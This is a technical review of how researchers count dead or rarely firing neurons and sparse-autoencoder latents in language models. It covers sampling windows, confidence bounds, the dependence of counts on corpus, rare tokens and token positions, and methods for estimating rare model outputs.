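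Calling these neurons permanently inactive claims more than a window of one step can establish. A neuron that fires on average once in 10 million tokens is silent in 90% of steps. If a layer consisted entirely of such neurons, about 90% of them would count as dead at every step, with a different 10% alive each time, so a steady share of dead neurons does not mean that the same neurons stay silent. Each step also contains few sequences. A language that appears in one sequence in 500 is missing from about 36% of steps, and any neuron that responds only to that language counts as dead in those steps.

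The length of the window also matters for attempts to revive dead neurons. After each step, Cetin and colleagues mixed random noise into the gate weights of neurons whose gate was always negative. If their test for this also covered a single step, then in nine steps out of ten the procedure would have altered a neuron that fires once in 10 million tokens. The procedure nearly eliminated dead neurons, and average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.6% with it and 46.2% without it. If it harmed neurons that fire rarely but are useful, those scores did not reflect the harm, though such tasks may not depend on these neurons much.

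The usual window for latents has been 10 million tokens. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They defined a latent as dead if it was not active on any token in a sample of 10 million. About 2% of latents were dead in the autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million.

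Those shares are now mainly of historical interest, because training methods have improved. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same window for autoencoders trained on GPT-4. In the largest, which had 16 million latents, only 7% were dead. They set each latent's initial input weights equal to its output weights and added a training term that uses dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents were dead in their tests. The window was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from training, not the number of tokens read.

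The window may still account for part of the remaining dead latents. A larger autoencoder has room for more specialised latents, and a latent for something that appears once in 30 million tokens has a 72% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million. Seven percent of 16 million is more than a million latents, and the count doesn't show how many of them never fire and how many would fire in a longer sample.

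*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* uses a window of 10,000 training steps, which it equates to 10 to 50 million tokens. It also defines a recovery rate, the share of latents silent in one window that fire in the next. During training, a latent can recover because its weights have changed or because a rare input has finally appeared. With frozen weights, only a rare input could cause recovery. A latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens would then have a 63% probability of recovering within a second window of 10 million, so a recovery rate near zero would be evidence that few of the silent latents are of that kind.

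The same study trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. TopK autoencoders left 80% to 88% of latents dead. The study's own design, which adjusts the penalty on activity for each latent, left 39% to 55% dead. The paper attributes part of these remaining dead latents to limited sampling, because a short training run may never activate very specialised latents. The run covered about 400 million tokens, so a latent that fires once in 100 million tokens would fire about four times. The paper also finds single-batch counts noisy, which is expected with batches of 4,096 tokens. By the rule of three, even a latent that fires on 7 tokens in 10,000 can be missing from a batch of that size.

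| Study | Units | Window in tokens | 3/n bound | Chance of silence for a unit that fires once in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cetin and colleagues | Neurons | About 1 million | 2.9 in 1 million | 90% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Latents | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 37% |
| Gao and colleagues | Latents | 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 37% |
| Voita and colleagues | Neurons | 20 million | 1.5 in 10 million | 14% |
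| *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* | Latents | 10 to 50 million | 3 in 10 million to 6 in 100 million | 37% to 0.7% |

The last two columns treat tokens as independent, so for units whose firings come in clumps they are too optimistic.

### A cluster of rare latents that fire together

The bounds above concern one unit at a time, but thousands of units can share the same rare inputs. Neel Nanda found such a case in 2023 and described it in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, which repeats an earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model. Nanda trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on 2 billion tokens. None of the latents were truly dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than 1 token in 10,000. In Anthropic's autoencoder, 4% of latents were dead and 7% were extremely rare.

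Late in training, most of the rare latents fired on about 3 to 10 of every 100,000 tokens. In a window of 10 million tokens, such a latent fires at least 300 times and counts as alive. Under a rule that requires a latent to fire on 1% of inputs, all of these latents would count as dead.

Nearly all the rare latents had input weights that pointed in almost the same direction, and on one input 95% of them, or more than 9,000, fired at once. Their zero counts in a sample are therefore not independent evidence. If a small sample contained no input of this kind, thousands of latents would show zero firings, and adding a single text could make most of them fire. Nanda also shuffled the activations from 1.5 million prompts before training, on the advice of Anthropic's researchers, so that each batch would hold few tokens from the same prompt. Shuffling adds no prompts, so it does not raise the chance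 of including a rare kind of input.

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the rare latents were slowly dying. A latent's input weights change only when it fires, so the rarer it becomes, the more slowly it moves towards never firing. If so, the frequency a researcher measures depends mostly on when training stopped. Nanda found the argument persuasive, and later reported truly dead latents and few extremely rare ones in autoencoders trained on a two-layer model. However, the frequencies of the rare latents in the original run had drifted upwards after about 1.6 billion tokens, which fits this explanation poorly. Nobody in the discussion tested the idea by following individual latents through training.

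### Estimating a frequency too low to sample

Counting firings discards most of the information in a neuron's pre-activations. If one neuron's highest pre-activation in 20 million tokens was −0.1 and another's was −15, neither fired, but the first came much closer. One way to use this information is to fit a probability distribution to the recorded pre-activations and estimate how much of it lies above zero.

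Suppose the pre-activations on 10,000 independent tokens have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Zero is then 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 standard deviations above the mean. If the pre-activations follow a normal distribution, the firing frequency is

P(z > 0) = 1 − Φ(4) ≈ 0.000032

or about 1 in 31,600. The neuron has a 73% chance of staying silent on the 10,000 tokens, yet the fit estimates its frequency to within roughly 13%, because 10,000 values pin down the mean and standard deviation closely.

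All of this depends on the shape of the distribution far from the mean, where the sample has few or no values. In the next table, the true distribution varies while the normal fit stays the same and always gives 3.2 in 100,000.

| True distribution of the pre-activation | True firing frequency | Error of the normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean −2, standard deviation 0.5 | 3.2 in 100,000 | None |
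| Uniform, with the same mean and standard deviation | 0 | Predicts firings that never happen |
| Laplace, with the same mean and standard deviation | 170 in 100,000 | About 55 times too low |
| Normal as above, except that the mean is +1 in one document in 1,000 | 100 in 100,000 | About 32 times too low |

The uniform distribution ends at −1.13, below zero, so that neuron is dead over the text in question. The normal fit cannot detect this, because a normal distribution has no upper limit and gives every neuron some chance of firing. With the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, the neuron would fire about 17 times in 10,000 tokens, so a researcher would notice the error. The last case is harder to catch because, if the 10,000 tokens come from ten documents, there is a 99% chance that none of the documents belongs to the exceptional group, and the recorded values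 then look normal.

Importance sampling avoids fitting a distribution. The researcher draws inputs from an altered distribution, Q, in which firings are more common, and corrects for the change. If P(x) is an input's probability in the original distribution and Q(x) its probability in the altered one, then

firing frequency = average over x drawn from Q of [P(x) / Q(x)] × [1 if the neuron fires on x, 0 if not]

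A neuron might fire only on one token, which makes up 1 in 100 million tokens of the original text. If a researcher raises that token's share to 1 in 100 and draws 10,000 inputs, the neuron fires about 100 times. Each firing has a weight of 0.00000001 ÷ 0.01, or one millionth. The estimated firing rate in the original text is then 100 × 0.000001 ÷ 10,000, which gives the correct value of 1 in 100 million.

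The method requires the original probability of every sampled input, which is easy to calculate for artificial text but generally unknown for real documents. It also requires an altered distribution that produces firings. If the neuron never fires in the sample, the estimate is zero, as in ordinary sampling.

### Experiments with rare output tokens

Two studies have tested methods of both kinds on language models, but to estimate how rarely a model gives a certain output token, not how rarely a neuron fires. The statistical problem is similar, because both events require a quantity computed from the input to cross a threshold, which it rarely does.

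Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They built eight kinds of artificial input, such as strings of English words or Python tokens, drawing each token independently. For each model and kind of input, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to measure how often each token in the vocabulary received the highest score. They then picked 256 tokens with frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1 billion and gave each estimation method only 65,536 model runs. With that many runs, ordinary sampling returns zero in most cases, and we can't tell from a zero whether the frequency is 1 in 10 billion or far lower.

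They compared four methods:

- Two used importance sampling. One raised the probability of individual tokens that tend to push up the target's score. The other changed whole inputs step by step, so it could also find combinations of tokens that work together.
- Two extrapolated from ordinary samples. One fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other split the model's final activation vectors into two uncorrelated parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

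The two importance sampling methods did best, followed by recombination. The normal fit was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. This test is the closest experimental parallel to the fit in the worked example, and its result counts against trusting such a fit. The parallel is imperfect because a token's score has to exceed about 48,000 others, while a neuron's pre-activation is a single weighted sum.

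That difference also matters for the recombination method, which splits each vector into a part along the direction that leads most directly to the target event and a remainder. For a neuron, the first part alone determines the pre-activation. Recombining the parts would therefore only reproduce pre-activations already in the sample, and a silent neuron would receive an estimate of zero. The method would need a different split to provide any information about dead neurons.

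Importance sampling has to find at least one input that produces the event, which can be very hard even when the event's frequency is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be infeasible to reverse. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random immediately gives its probability. They are also still interested in extrapolation, despite its weaker results, because it could offer new ways to make a model's unwanted rare outputs even rarer. Using importance sampling for this purpose amounts to adversarial training, an established method in which developers search for inputs that cause an unwanted output and train the model on them.

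In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu question how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Wu and Hilton's score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true frequencies. Parulekar and Liu point out that these frequencies are unknown in practice. They introduce a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise estimates that are too low. On the same benchmark, importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens.

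Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. It sets a series of rising thresholds and multiplies together the chance of passing each one, given that the previous one has been passed:

P(event) = P(pass level 1) × P(pass level 2, given level 1) × … × P(pass the last level, given the one before)

Nine stages, each with a one in ten chance, have a combined probability of 1 in 1 billion, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate each stage. The method samples activation vectors from a fitted distribution instead of searching for text. During tuning, the error score was typically about five times as high with a normal distribution as with a heavier-tailed one, which suggests that the model's activations have more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

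When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. For a researcher about to delete silent neurons, an underestimate is the more dangerous error because it makes a neuron that sometimes fires look safe to remove.

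The true frequencies in this benchmark also come from counting. An event with a frequency of 1 in 1 billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference value has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparisons after filtering out the least reliable values and found that their method's advantage was concentrated among the rarest events.

They also warn that some of the activation vectors their method samples may not correspond to any actual text. A neuron that is dead over all token sequences could therefore receive a positive estimate because of vectors that the earlier layers never produce.

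## The kind of text read: web pages, code, mathematics and other languages

If a neuron never fires on a sample of English web pages, a researcher can put an upper bound on how often it fires on English web pages in general. That bound may not hold for other text that users enter, such as Rust code or Tibetan. How well it carries over depends on how common each kind of text is in the sample and in actual use.

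### Carrying a bound from one corpus to another

Let P be the distribution of text from which the researcher drew the probe dataset, and Q the distribution of text on which the neuron's behaviour matters. P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of drawing the input x, which is a token with the text before it. The neuron's firing frequency under Q, written f_Q, is the total probability of the inputs that make it fire:

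f_Q = sum of Q(x) over every x on which the neuron fires

Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) gives

f_Q = sum of [Q(x) / P(x)] × P(x) over the same x

Let M be the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) on any input. Replacing every ratio with M can only raise the sum, and the remaining terms add up to f_P, the firing frequency under P. Therefore

f_Q ≤ M × f_P

Suppose a neuron fires on a fraction f_P of tokens from P and a fraction f_Q of tokens from Q, and M is the largest ratio of a token's probability in Q to its probability in P, counting its context as part of the token. If the neuron is silent on n independent tokens from P, f_P is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, so f_Q is at most about 3M/n. If one kind of text is 50 times as common in Q as in P, M is at least 50, and reaching a given bound on f_Q takes at least 50 times as many tokens as it would if P and Q were the same.

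When Q contains text that P lacks, P(x) is zero for some inputs, M is infinite, and the inequality gives no limit at all. A researcher can still use it for the remaining text. If s is the share of Q that P never produces, and M′ is the largest ratio on the inputs that P can produce, then

f_Q ≤ M′ × f_P + s

If 2% of the tokens users type are of a kind missing from the probe dataset, a neuron that never fires on that dataset could still fire on up to 2% of users' tokens. Testing it on more of the same kind of data cannot lower that limit.

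In practice nobody knows the probability of an individual document, but a researcher can estimate the share of each kind of text in the two corpora, then calculate M by assuming that text of each kind has the same distribution in both. This assumption can be wrong, for example if the probe dataset has encyclopedia articles in a language and the users write chat messages in it.

If a language makes up 0.001% of a web corpus, or one token in 100,000, a probe dataset of 20 million tokens from that corpus contains about 200 tokens in the language. For a neuron that never fires on the dataset, the bound on its firing rate on the web corpus is 1.5 in 10 million. The next table shows how this bound changes as the language becomes more common in the text of interest.

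| Share of the language in the text of interest | M | 95% bound on the firing frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, as in the web corpus | 1 | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.5 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1.5 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 100,000 | 1.5 in 100 |

The last row is the rule of three applied to the 200 tokens in the language (3 ÷ 200 = 0.015), because the rest of the sample gives no information about that language.

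Even this is too optimistic, because tokens are grouped into documents. If the dataset consists of 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the expected number of documents in the language is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that the dataset contains none. The document bound of 1.5 in 10,000, multiplied by 100,000, gives 15, which is useless as a limit on a share that cannot exceed 1. A neuron could fire on every token in this language and still usually never fire on the probe dataset.

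To show that the neuron fires in at most 5% of the language's documents, the researcher needs about 60 documents in the language without a firing. A random sample of the web corpus would need about 6 million documents, or 6 billion tokens, to include that many. Collecting 60 documents in the language directly takes 60,000 tokens.

The same reasoning supports using mixed probe datasets. If a dataset has equal parts of k kinds of text, M is k for any one of them. Voita and colleagues counted silent neurons on a mixture of nine kinds of text. If each kind had supplied an equal part of the 20 million tokens, the bound for any one kind would have been about 1.4 in 1 million, nine times the bound for the mixture. But their main result is a single count for the whole mixture, so it does not show how many neurons were silent on mathematics but fired on code.

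### How far activity depends on the text

Several studies show that many neurons fire more often on some kinds of text than on others, so the kind of text used in a test can affect whether a neuron is judged dead, though most of these studies did not measure whether neurons stayed silent.

In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave BLOOMZ-7B, a multilingual model, the same questions in ten languages, including English, Russian, Thai and Turkish. They called a neuron non-activated on a question if its output at the last token, where the model makes its prediction, was zero or negative in all ten languages. Non-activated neurons were the most common of the four types they defined. Yet in a task that tests factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of these neurons stayed non-activated on every question in the test set.

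Since each question came in all ten languages, the differences between questions must come from their content. Even within one task, a neuron being inactive on one question did not reliably predict that it would be inactive on the next. When Wang and colleagues checked every token of a question instead of only the last, fewer than 0.8% of the non-activated neurons stayed inactive throughout. Any neuron that is dead over all token sequences would have to be among these, so very few of the model's neurons can be dead. Wang and colleagues concluded that people should be cautious about removing inactive neurons.

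These shares are far below the 70% of neurons that are silent in some layers of the largest OPT model. We can't tell whether the ten languages explain the difference, because BLOOMZ and OPT differ in much else, including their training data, and Wang and colleagues did not run an OPT model on the same questions.

Other studies measured selectivity, meaning that a neuron fires much more often on one kind of text than on others. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked for neurons specific to one language in CodeLlama 7B, a model trained mainly on code, and the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B. The search used up to 50,000 files in each of eleven programming languages (C, C++, C#, Go, HTML, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust) and up to 50,000 English Wikipedia articles.

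Their selection rule starts from p_z, the share of tokens in language z on which the neuron's gate has a positive output. Dividing each p_z by the sum over all twelve languages gives shares p′_z that add up to 1, and the entropy of these shares measures how evenly the firing is spread:

H = −sum over all languages z of p′_z × log p′_z

A neuron's entropy H is zero if it fires on only one language and log 12, or about 2.48, if it fires equally often on all twelve. Kargaran and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided that each fired on more than about 53% of the tokens (CodeLlama) or 55% (Llama 3.1) in at least one language. They then selected an equal number for each language, about 400 in the main test.

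A neuron with low entropy can still fire on every language. Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of Rust tokens and on 1% of the tokens in each of the other eleven languages. Its entropy is about 0.80, so it counts as strongly concentrated on Rust under the rule. In a probe dataset of 20,000 Python tokens, it would fire about 200 times.

Most of the neurons selected in this way were in the lowest five layers, with a smaller group about two-thirds of the way up. The neurons exclusive to a single programming language were mostly in the last three layers. By contrast, the silent neurons of the OPT models were all in the first half of the network.

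Kargaran and colleagues also set the selected neurons to zero. In Llama 3.1, this usually damaged predictions in the target language more than in the others, but the difference was small for C# and Java, which the model represents much like several other programming languages. In CodeLlama, only English had clearly separate neurons. A probe dataset of Python files may therefore activate most of CodeLlama's code neurons but fewer of Llama 3.1's.

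The kind of text also matters in mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer holds many small feedforward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons for each domain of text in six such models. Two samples from the same domain shared 51% to 68% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 8% to 13%. Randomly chosen sets would have shared about 1%. When two sets of inputs had the same content but one asked for free text and the other was multiple choice, the overlap averaged 35%. Singh and Sajjad counted dead neurons only on prompts that call for a one-word answer, so their counts might differ on long documents.

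*Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports language-specific neurons for 21 languages in Llama 3.1, including 1,492 for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese. A language that is rare on the web can therefore have many neurons associated with it, and a probe dataset without Tibetan would give the Tibetan neurons fewer occasions to fire. Related languages can share many of these neurons. Swedish and Danish had 290 in common, about three-quarters of each language's total, so Danish text would also test most of the Swedish neurons.

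Counting only positive outputs can miss language-specific neurons altogether. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares a neuron's full range of outputs in two languages, k and k′, by the area that the two distributions share:

S = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv

Here p_k(v) is the probability density of output v on text in language k. S is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. Using 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages, this method identified neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose outputs distinguish English from the other languages mainly in the negative range. Replacing the outputs of the neurons selected for English with their average over the other languages raised the model's negative log-likelihood, a measure of prediction error, by 1.47 on English Wikipedia. Doing the same with the English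 neurons selected by two older, entropy-based methods had no measurable effect.

Because Llama's gates use SiLU, a neuron whose gate never rises above zero can still make a difference to one language.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, judged neurons by their effect on the output rather than by whether they fired. They studied 20 open models on 1,000 sentences in each of six languages, including Swahili and Thai. A neuron counted as activated by a sentence if removing it changed the model's output vector by at least a set amount, and as related to a language if this held for every test sentence in that language. Often fewer than 1% of a model's neurons met the standard for a language. Failing it did not mean a neuron was silent, and many that failed presumably fired all the time but had too little effect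 on at least one sentence. The study also counts any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, which is broader than the usual definition.

Chen and colleagues found that newer models in a series had a higher ratio of neurons important in all six languages to neurons important in fewer, as in Qwen 2.5 compared with Qwen 1.5. Measurements on older models may therefore overstate how separate languages are in newer ones.

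Attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, give a clearer example of a part that is active on one kind of text and dormant on another. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B that was active on code from GitHub and dormant on Wikipedia. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions on GitHub data much worse. Someone who tested the head only on Wikipedia could have judged it useless and removed it.

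*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that a single unit in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can seem to encode one simple concept when it encodes something far more complex. The paper attributes this partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors and partly to common corpora being "narrow slices of possible English sentences". A concept that fits a unit's activations on one corpus may therefore not fit them on another. This result concerns what a unit seems to encode, not whether it ever fires.

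### Rnj-1 and Laguna: the same dead neurons on four datasets

Dewulf and colleagues report the strongest evidence that the kind of text can matter very little. They study Muon, a popular optimizer (a rule that turns the training signal into changes to the weights). In a feedforward layer with more neurons than inputs, Muon can keep giving the same neurons tiny updates, and some of them end up contributing almost nothing. To see whether this had happened in released models, Dewulf and colleagues froze the weights of two models trained with Muon and ran each on several datasets.

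Their test for a dead neuron combines a measure of training signal with a measure of output. For the signal, they accumulate the gradients for a weight matrix, which has one row for each of m neurons and one column for each of n inputs, into a matrix G of the same shape. They factor it by singular value decomposition, G = UΣVᵀ, where the n columns of U have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The leverage of neuron i is the sum of the squares in row i of U:

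leverage_i = U_i1² + U_i2² + … + U_in²

The leverages of all m neurons add up to n, so the average is n/m. A neuron's leverage equals the squared length of its row in Muon's update, apart from a common scale, and so shows how much Muon would change that neuron's weights. A neuron counts as dead on a dataset if it meets both of these conditions:

- Its leverage is below 1% of the average, in the gate weights and in the other set of input weights.
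- Its typical output (the root mean square over the data) is below 5% of the median in its layer.

The output condition matters because a low training signal alone can mean that a neuron has already learned a stable pattern. In the later layers of one model, many neurons had low leverage but large outputs, so they did not count as dead.

That model was Rnj-1, an 8.3-billion-parameter model from Essential AI. The other was Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model with an ordinary feedforward block in its first layer.

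| Dataset | Kind of text | Dead neurons in Rnj-1 (of 524,288) | Dead neurons in Laguna-XS.2, first layer (of 8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| NemotronCC v2, high-quality split | Filtered web pages | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Nemotron-CC-Code | Code | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| UltraData-Math | Mathematics questions and answers | 5,627 | 2,338 |

About 1.1% of Rnj-1's neurons were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. Some 99.8% of these, roughly 5,620 neurons, were dead on all four datasets, so only about ten neurons per dataset were dead there but alive on at least one other. In Laguna's first layer, about 28.5% of the neurons were dead, and practically all of them were dead on all four datasets. If 28.5% of the neurons had been dead on each dataset independently, only 2.3% of those dead on one would also have been dead on the other three.

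Dewulf and colleagues infer that these neurons contribute little to the model's computation in general, rather than being specialised for a kind of data missing from the test. Their training experiments support this. Dead neurons disappeared in all their runs when they added a step to Muon that evens out the updates across neurons, which suggests that the training rule causes them.

However, a neuron can meet the output condition even if it responds strongly to some text, because the condition uses an average. Suppose the median output in a layer is 0.2, so the limit is 0.01, and a neuron outputs 3.0 on every token of the rare language in the earlier example and zero on everything else. The language makes up 0.001% of the data, so the neuron's root mean square output is 3 × √0.00001, or about 0.0095, which is below the limit.

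The choice of datasets also limits the result. Web pages, code and mathematics are the kinds of text model developers use most. The test had no dataset of rare languages and no inputs designed to make the neurons fire. Both models were trained with Muon, which dates from 2024, so the result may not apply to the silent neurons in the older OPT models. Dewulf and colleagues call the study "preliminary" because they could not follow the neurons through training. They chose the cutoffs because these had worked on their own, smaller models.

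### What overlap between datasets can separate

Comparing datasets is useful because a count of dead neurons on one kind of text includes both neurons that never activate and neurons that activate on other kinds of text. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) notes this for sparse autoencoders trained on artificial languages, where a count of dead latents for one part of speech includes latents that are always inactive and latents that are inactive only for that part of speech.

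Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that are silent on a sample of English web text. Of these, 850 never fire on any ordinary text, 100 fire only on code, and 50 fire only on Tibetan. A researcher adds other kinds of text one at a time and records how many of the 1,000 have still not fired.

| Text read so far | Neurons silent on all of it |
|---|---|
| English web pages | 1,000 |
| Also mathematics written in English | 1,000 |
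| Also code | 900 |
| Also Tibetan | 850 |

The number of silent neurons can only fall as the researcher adds text. After mathematics is added, the overlap is 100%, but 15% of the silent neurons are specialists. A perfect overlap is evidence against specialists only for the kinds of text tested, so the roughly 5,620 shared neurons in Rnj-1 could include some that fire only on Tibetan.

Datasets also overlap in content. Web pages often contain code and formulas, so a neuron that fires only on code may fire often enough on a web dataset to count as alive there, which leaves it out of the comparison. The four datasets in the Rnj-1 test would separate dead neurons from specialised ones more clearly if each contained only one kind of text, and some of the near-perfect agreement may come from this mixing.

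Small samples cause the opposite error, making neurons look specialised when they are not. A neuron that fires on one token in a million, in every kind of text, has a 37% chance of being silent on a sample of a million tokens. If all the neurons in a layer were like this, only 37% of those silent on a million tokens of web text would also be silent on a million tokens of code. Comparing two samples from the same corpus reveals the problem, because the overlap would again be only 37%. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* includes a comparison of this kind in its overlaps within a domain. In the Rnj-1 test, an agreement of 99.8% leaves hardly any room for chance differences between samples.

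### The untested case of many languages

No published study appears to have taken neurons that counted as dead on one corpus and tested them on a wide range of languages. Wang and colleagues used ten languages, but only on short questions from a few tasks. Studies of language-specific neurons select neurons that behave differently in different languages, so they leave out any neuron that was silent in every language tested.

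The test would not need much computation. Sixty documents of 1,000 tokens in each of 200 languages come to 12 million tokens, fewer than the 20 million that Voita and colleagues used. If a neuron never fired in a language's 60 documents, the 95% upper bound on the share of documents in that language in which it fires would be 5%. Lowering this bound to 1% would take 300 documents per language, or 60 million tokens. The weights of Rnj-1 are public, so a researcher could start with its roughly 5,620 shared dead neurons and record each one's highest gate pre-activation in every language. If a neuron's gate rose well above zero in even one language, that neuron would be a specialist that tests on the four original datasets had missed.

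## Rare tokens and token positions

Even a probe dataset with documents in 200 languages can lack the one token that makes a neuron fire, because every vocabulary has tokens that hardly any text uses. The dataset can also lack the token positions at which a neuron fires. If a researcher cuts each text after 128 tokens, a neuron that fires only beyond the thousandth token will not fire, no matter how many texts the researcher adds.

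A dataset of 20 million tokens can miss rare entries in OPT's vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries. Each entry appears 400 times on average, but a few thousand common tokens make up most of any text. An entry that occurs once per 100 million tokens would probably not appear at all.

### Neurons that detect particular tokens

Some neurons in the OPT models fire when the current token belongs to a small group, whatever text comes before it. Voita and colleagues call them token detectors and identified them in three steps:

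1. They selected neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of the firings.
2. For each of these neurons, they kept only the tokens on which it fires at least 95% of the time.
3. They counted the neuron as a detector if the remaining tokens together still account for at least 95% of its firings.

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 detectors, about 0.2% of its feedforward neurons. Most of them respond to variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". The detectors in any one layer cover no more than 1,500 tokens, but different layers mostly cover different tokens. Together they cover more than 10,000, about a fifth of the vocabulary. When a detector fires, its output usually also removes information about the current token from the residual stream, so deleting it would change what the model computes on that token.

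A detector does not fire if its token never occurs in the probe dataset, and adding text changes this only if the text contains the token. A single occurrence would usually be enough, since a detector fires on at least 95% of its token's occurrences.

Missing tokens can probably explain only a small part of the silent neurons in OPT. Suppose 2,000 of the 50,000 vocabulary entries were missing from the 20 million tokens. The known detectors cover about two tokens each, so at that rate about 1,000 detectors across the whole model would cover the missing entries. But a single layer has more than 25,800 silent neurons. Missing tokens could account for that many only if rare tokens had far more detectors each than common ones.

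A dataset is more likely to miss longer patterns. The same study found neurons that respond to particular sequences of three tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion such sequences, but a dataset of 20 million tokens contains at most 20 million of them. Most of the missing sequences are nonsense, but many are ordinary phrases.

Measures of how selective a neuron is can also miss rare tokens. *TopK Language Models* (2025) uses token entropy, which sums a neuron's activations on each vocabulary entry, converts the sums into shares and measures how widely the shares are spread. Because the sums depend on how often each token occurs, rare tokens hardly count. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on a word that makes up 5% of the text and 10 on a token that occurs once in 10 million. The rare token's share is about 0.00002, so the neuron appears to detect only the common word.

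### Neurons that respond to position

While counting silent neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed that some neurons fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. OPT has a learned vector for each of its 2,048 positions and adds it to the vector of the token at that position, so a neuron can respond to position directly.

To find more such neurons, they ran full-length texts from Wikipedia, mathematics exercises and program code, and calculated how much a neuron's position reveals about whether it fires:

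I = (1/T) × sum over all positions of [ f_pos × log(f_pos / f) + (1 − f_pos) × log((1 − f_pos) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is 2,048, f_pos is the share of texts in which the neuron fires at a given position, and f is its firing frequency over all positions. I is zero if the neuron fires equally often at every position. Neurons with I above 0.05 counted as positional.

Some neurons in the OPT models fire only before or only after a certain position. Others fire in several separate ranges of positions. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten of these neurons have ranges that are shifted copies of one another and together cover every position. The larger models have no neurons with such repeating ranges, though position still affects some of their neurons.

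The cutoff of 0.05 excludes the neurons that prompted the search. If a neuron always fires at the first three positions and never elsewhere, f is 3 ÷ 2,048, or about 0.0015, and I is only 0.011 with natural logarithms. A neuron that fires only at the start of a text would have to fire at about the first 18 positions to reach the cutoff. The published counts of positional neurons therefore probably leave out neurons that respond only to the first few positions.

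Many newer models, including Llama, do not add position vectors to their tokens, but they can still have neurons that depend on position. When Voita and colleagues trained a small OPT model without position vectors, it developed neurons that distinguish early positions from late ones, though none with repeating ranges of positions.

### Window length and the beginning-of-text token

Many models use a special token to mark the start of each text. Voita and colleagues left this token out when they identified token detectors, because it accounted for most of the firings of many neurons. A neuron that fires only on this token will appear dead in a test that excludes it.

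The table shows how this choice and the window length (here, the number of tokens in each text the model reads) affect the results for three invented neurons. Each neuron fires whenever its condition holds. The beginning-of-text token is at position 1.

| The neuron fires only at | 2,048-token windows, all positions recorded | 2,048-token windows, position 1 left out | 128-token windows, all positions recorded |
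|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.05% of tokens | Silent | 0.8% of tokens |
| Positions 2 to 4 | 0.15% | 0.15% | 2.3% |
| Positions above 1,024 | 50% | 50% | Silent |

Shorter windows make the neuron that responds to late positions look dead, and they make the other two fire 16 times as often. Under Norton's 1 percent rule, the neuron for positions 2 to 4 would count as dead with long windows but alive with short ones.

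*Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that other tokens never update the first token through attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) adds that the attention block therefore applies the same fixed linear transformation to the first token in every prompt. If every text begins with the same token, every text produces the same vectors at position 1. A dataset of 20 million tokens in 2,048-token windows then contains about 9,800 copies of this input, and one run is enough to show which neurons fire on it.

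*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that activations on the beginning-of-text token can be orders of magnitude higher than those on normal text. One sparse autoencoder latent, labelled "monetary values and financial information", reached 156.0 on this token. For some latents, the highest listed activation occurs only on this token.

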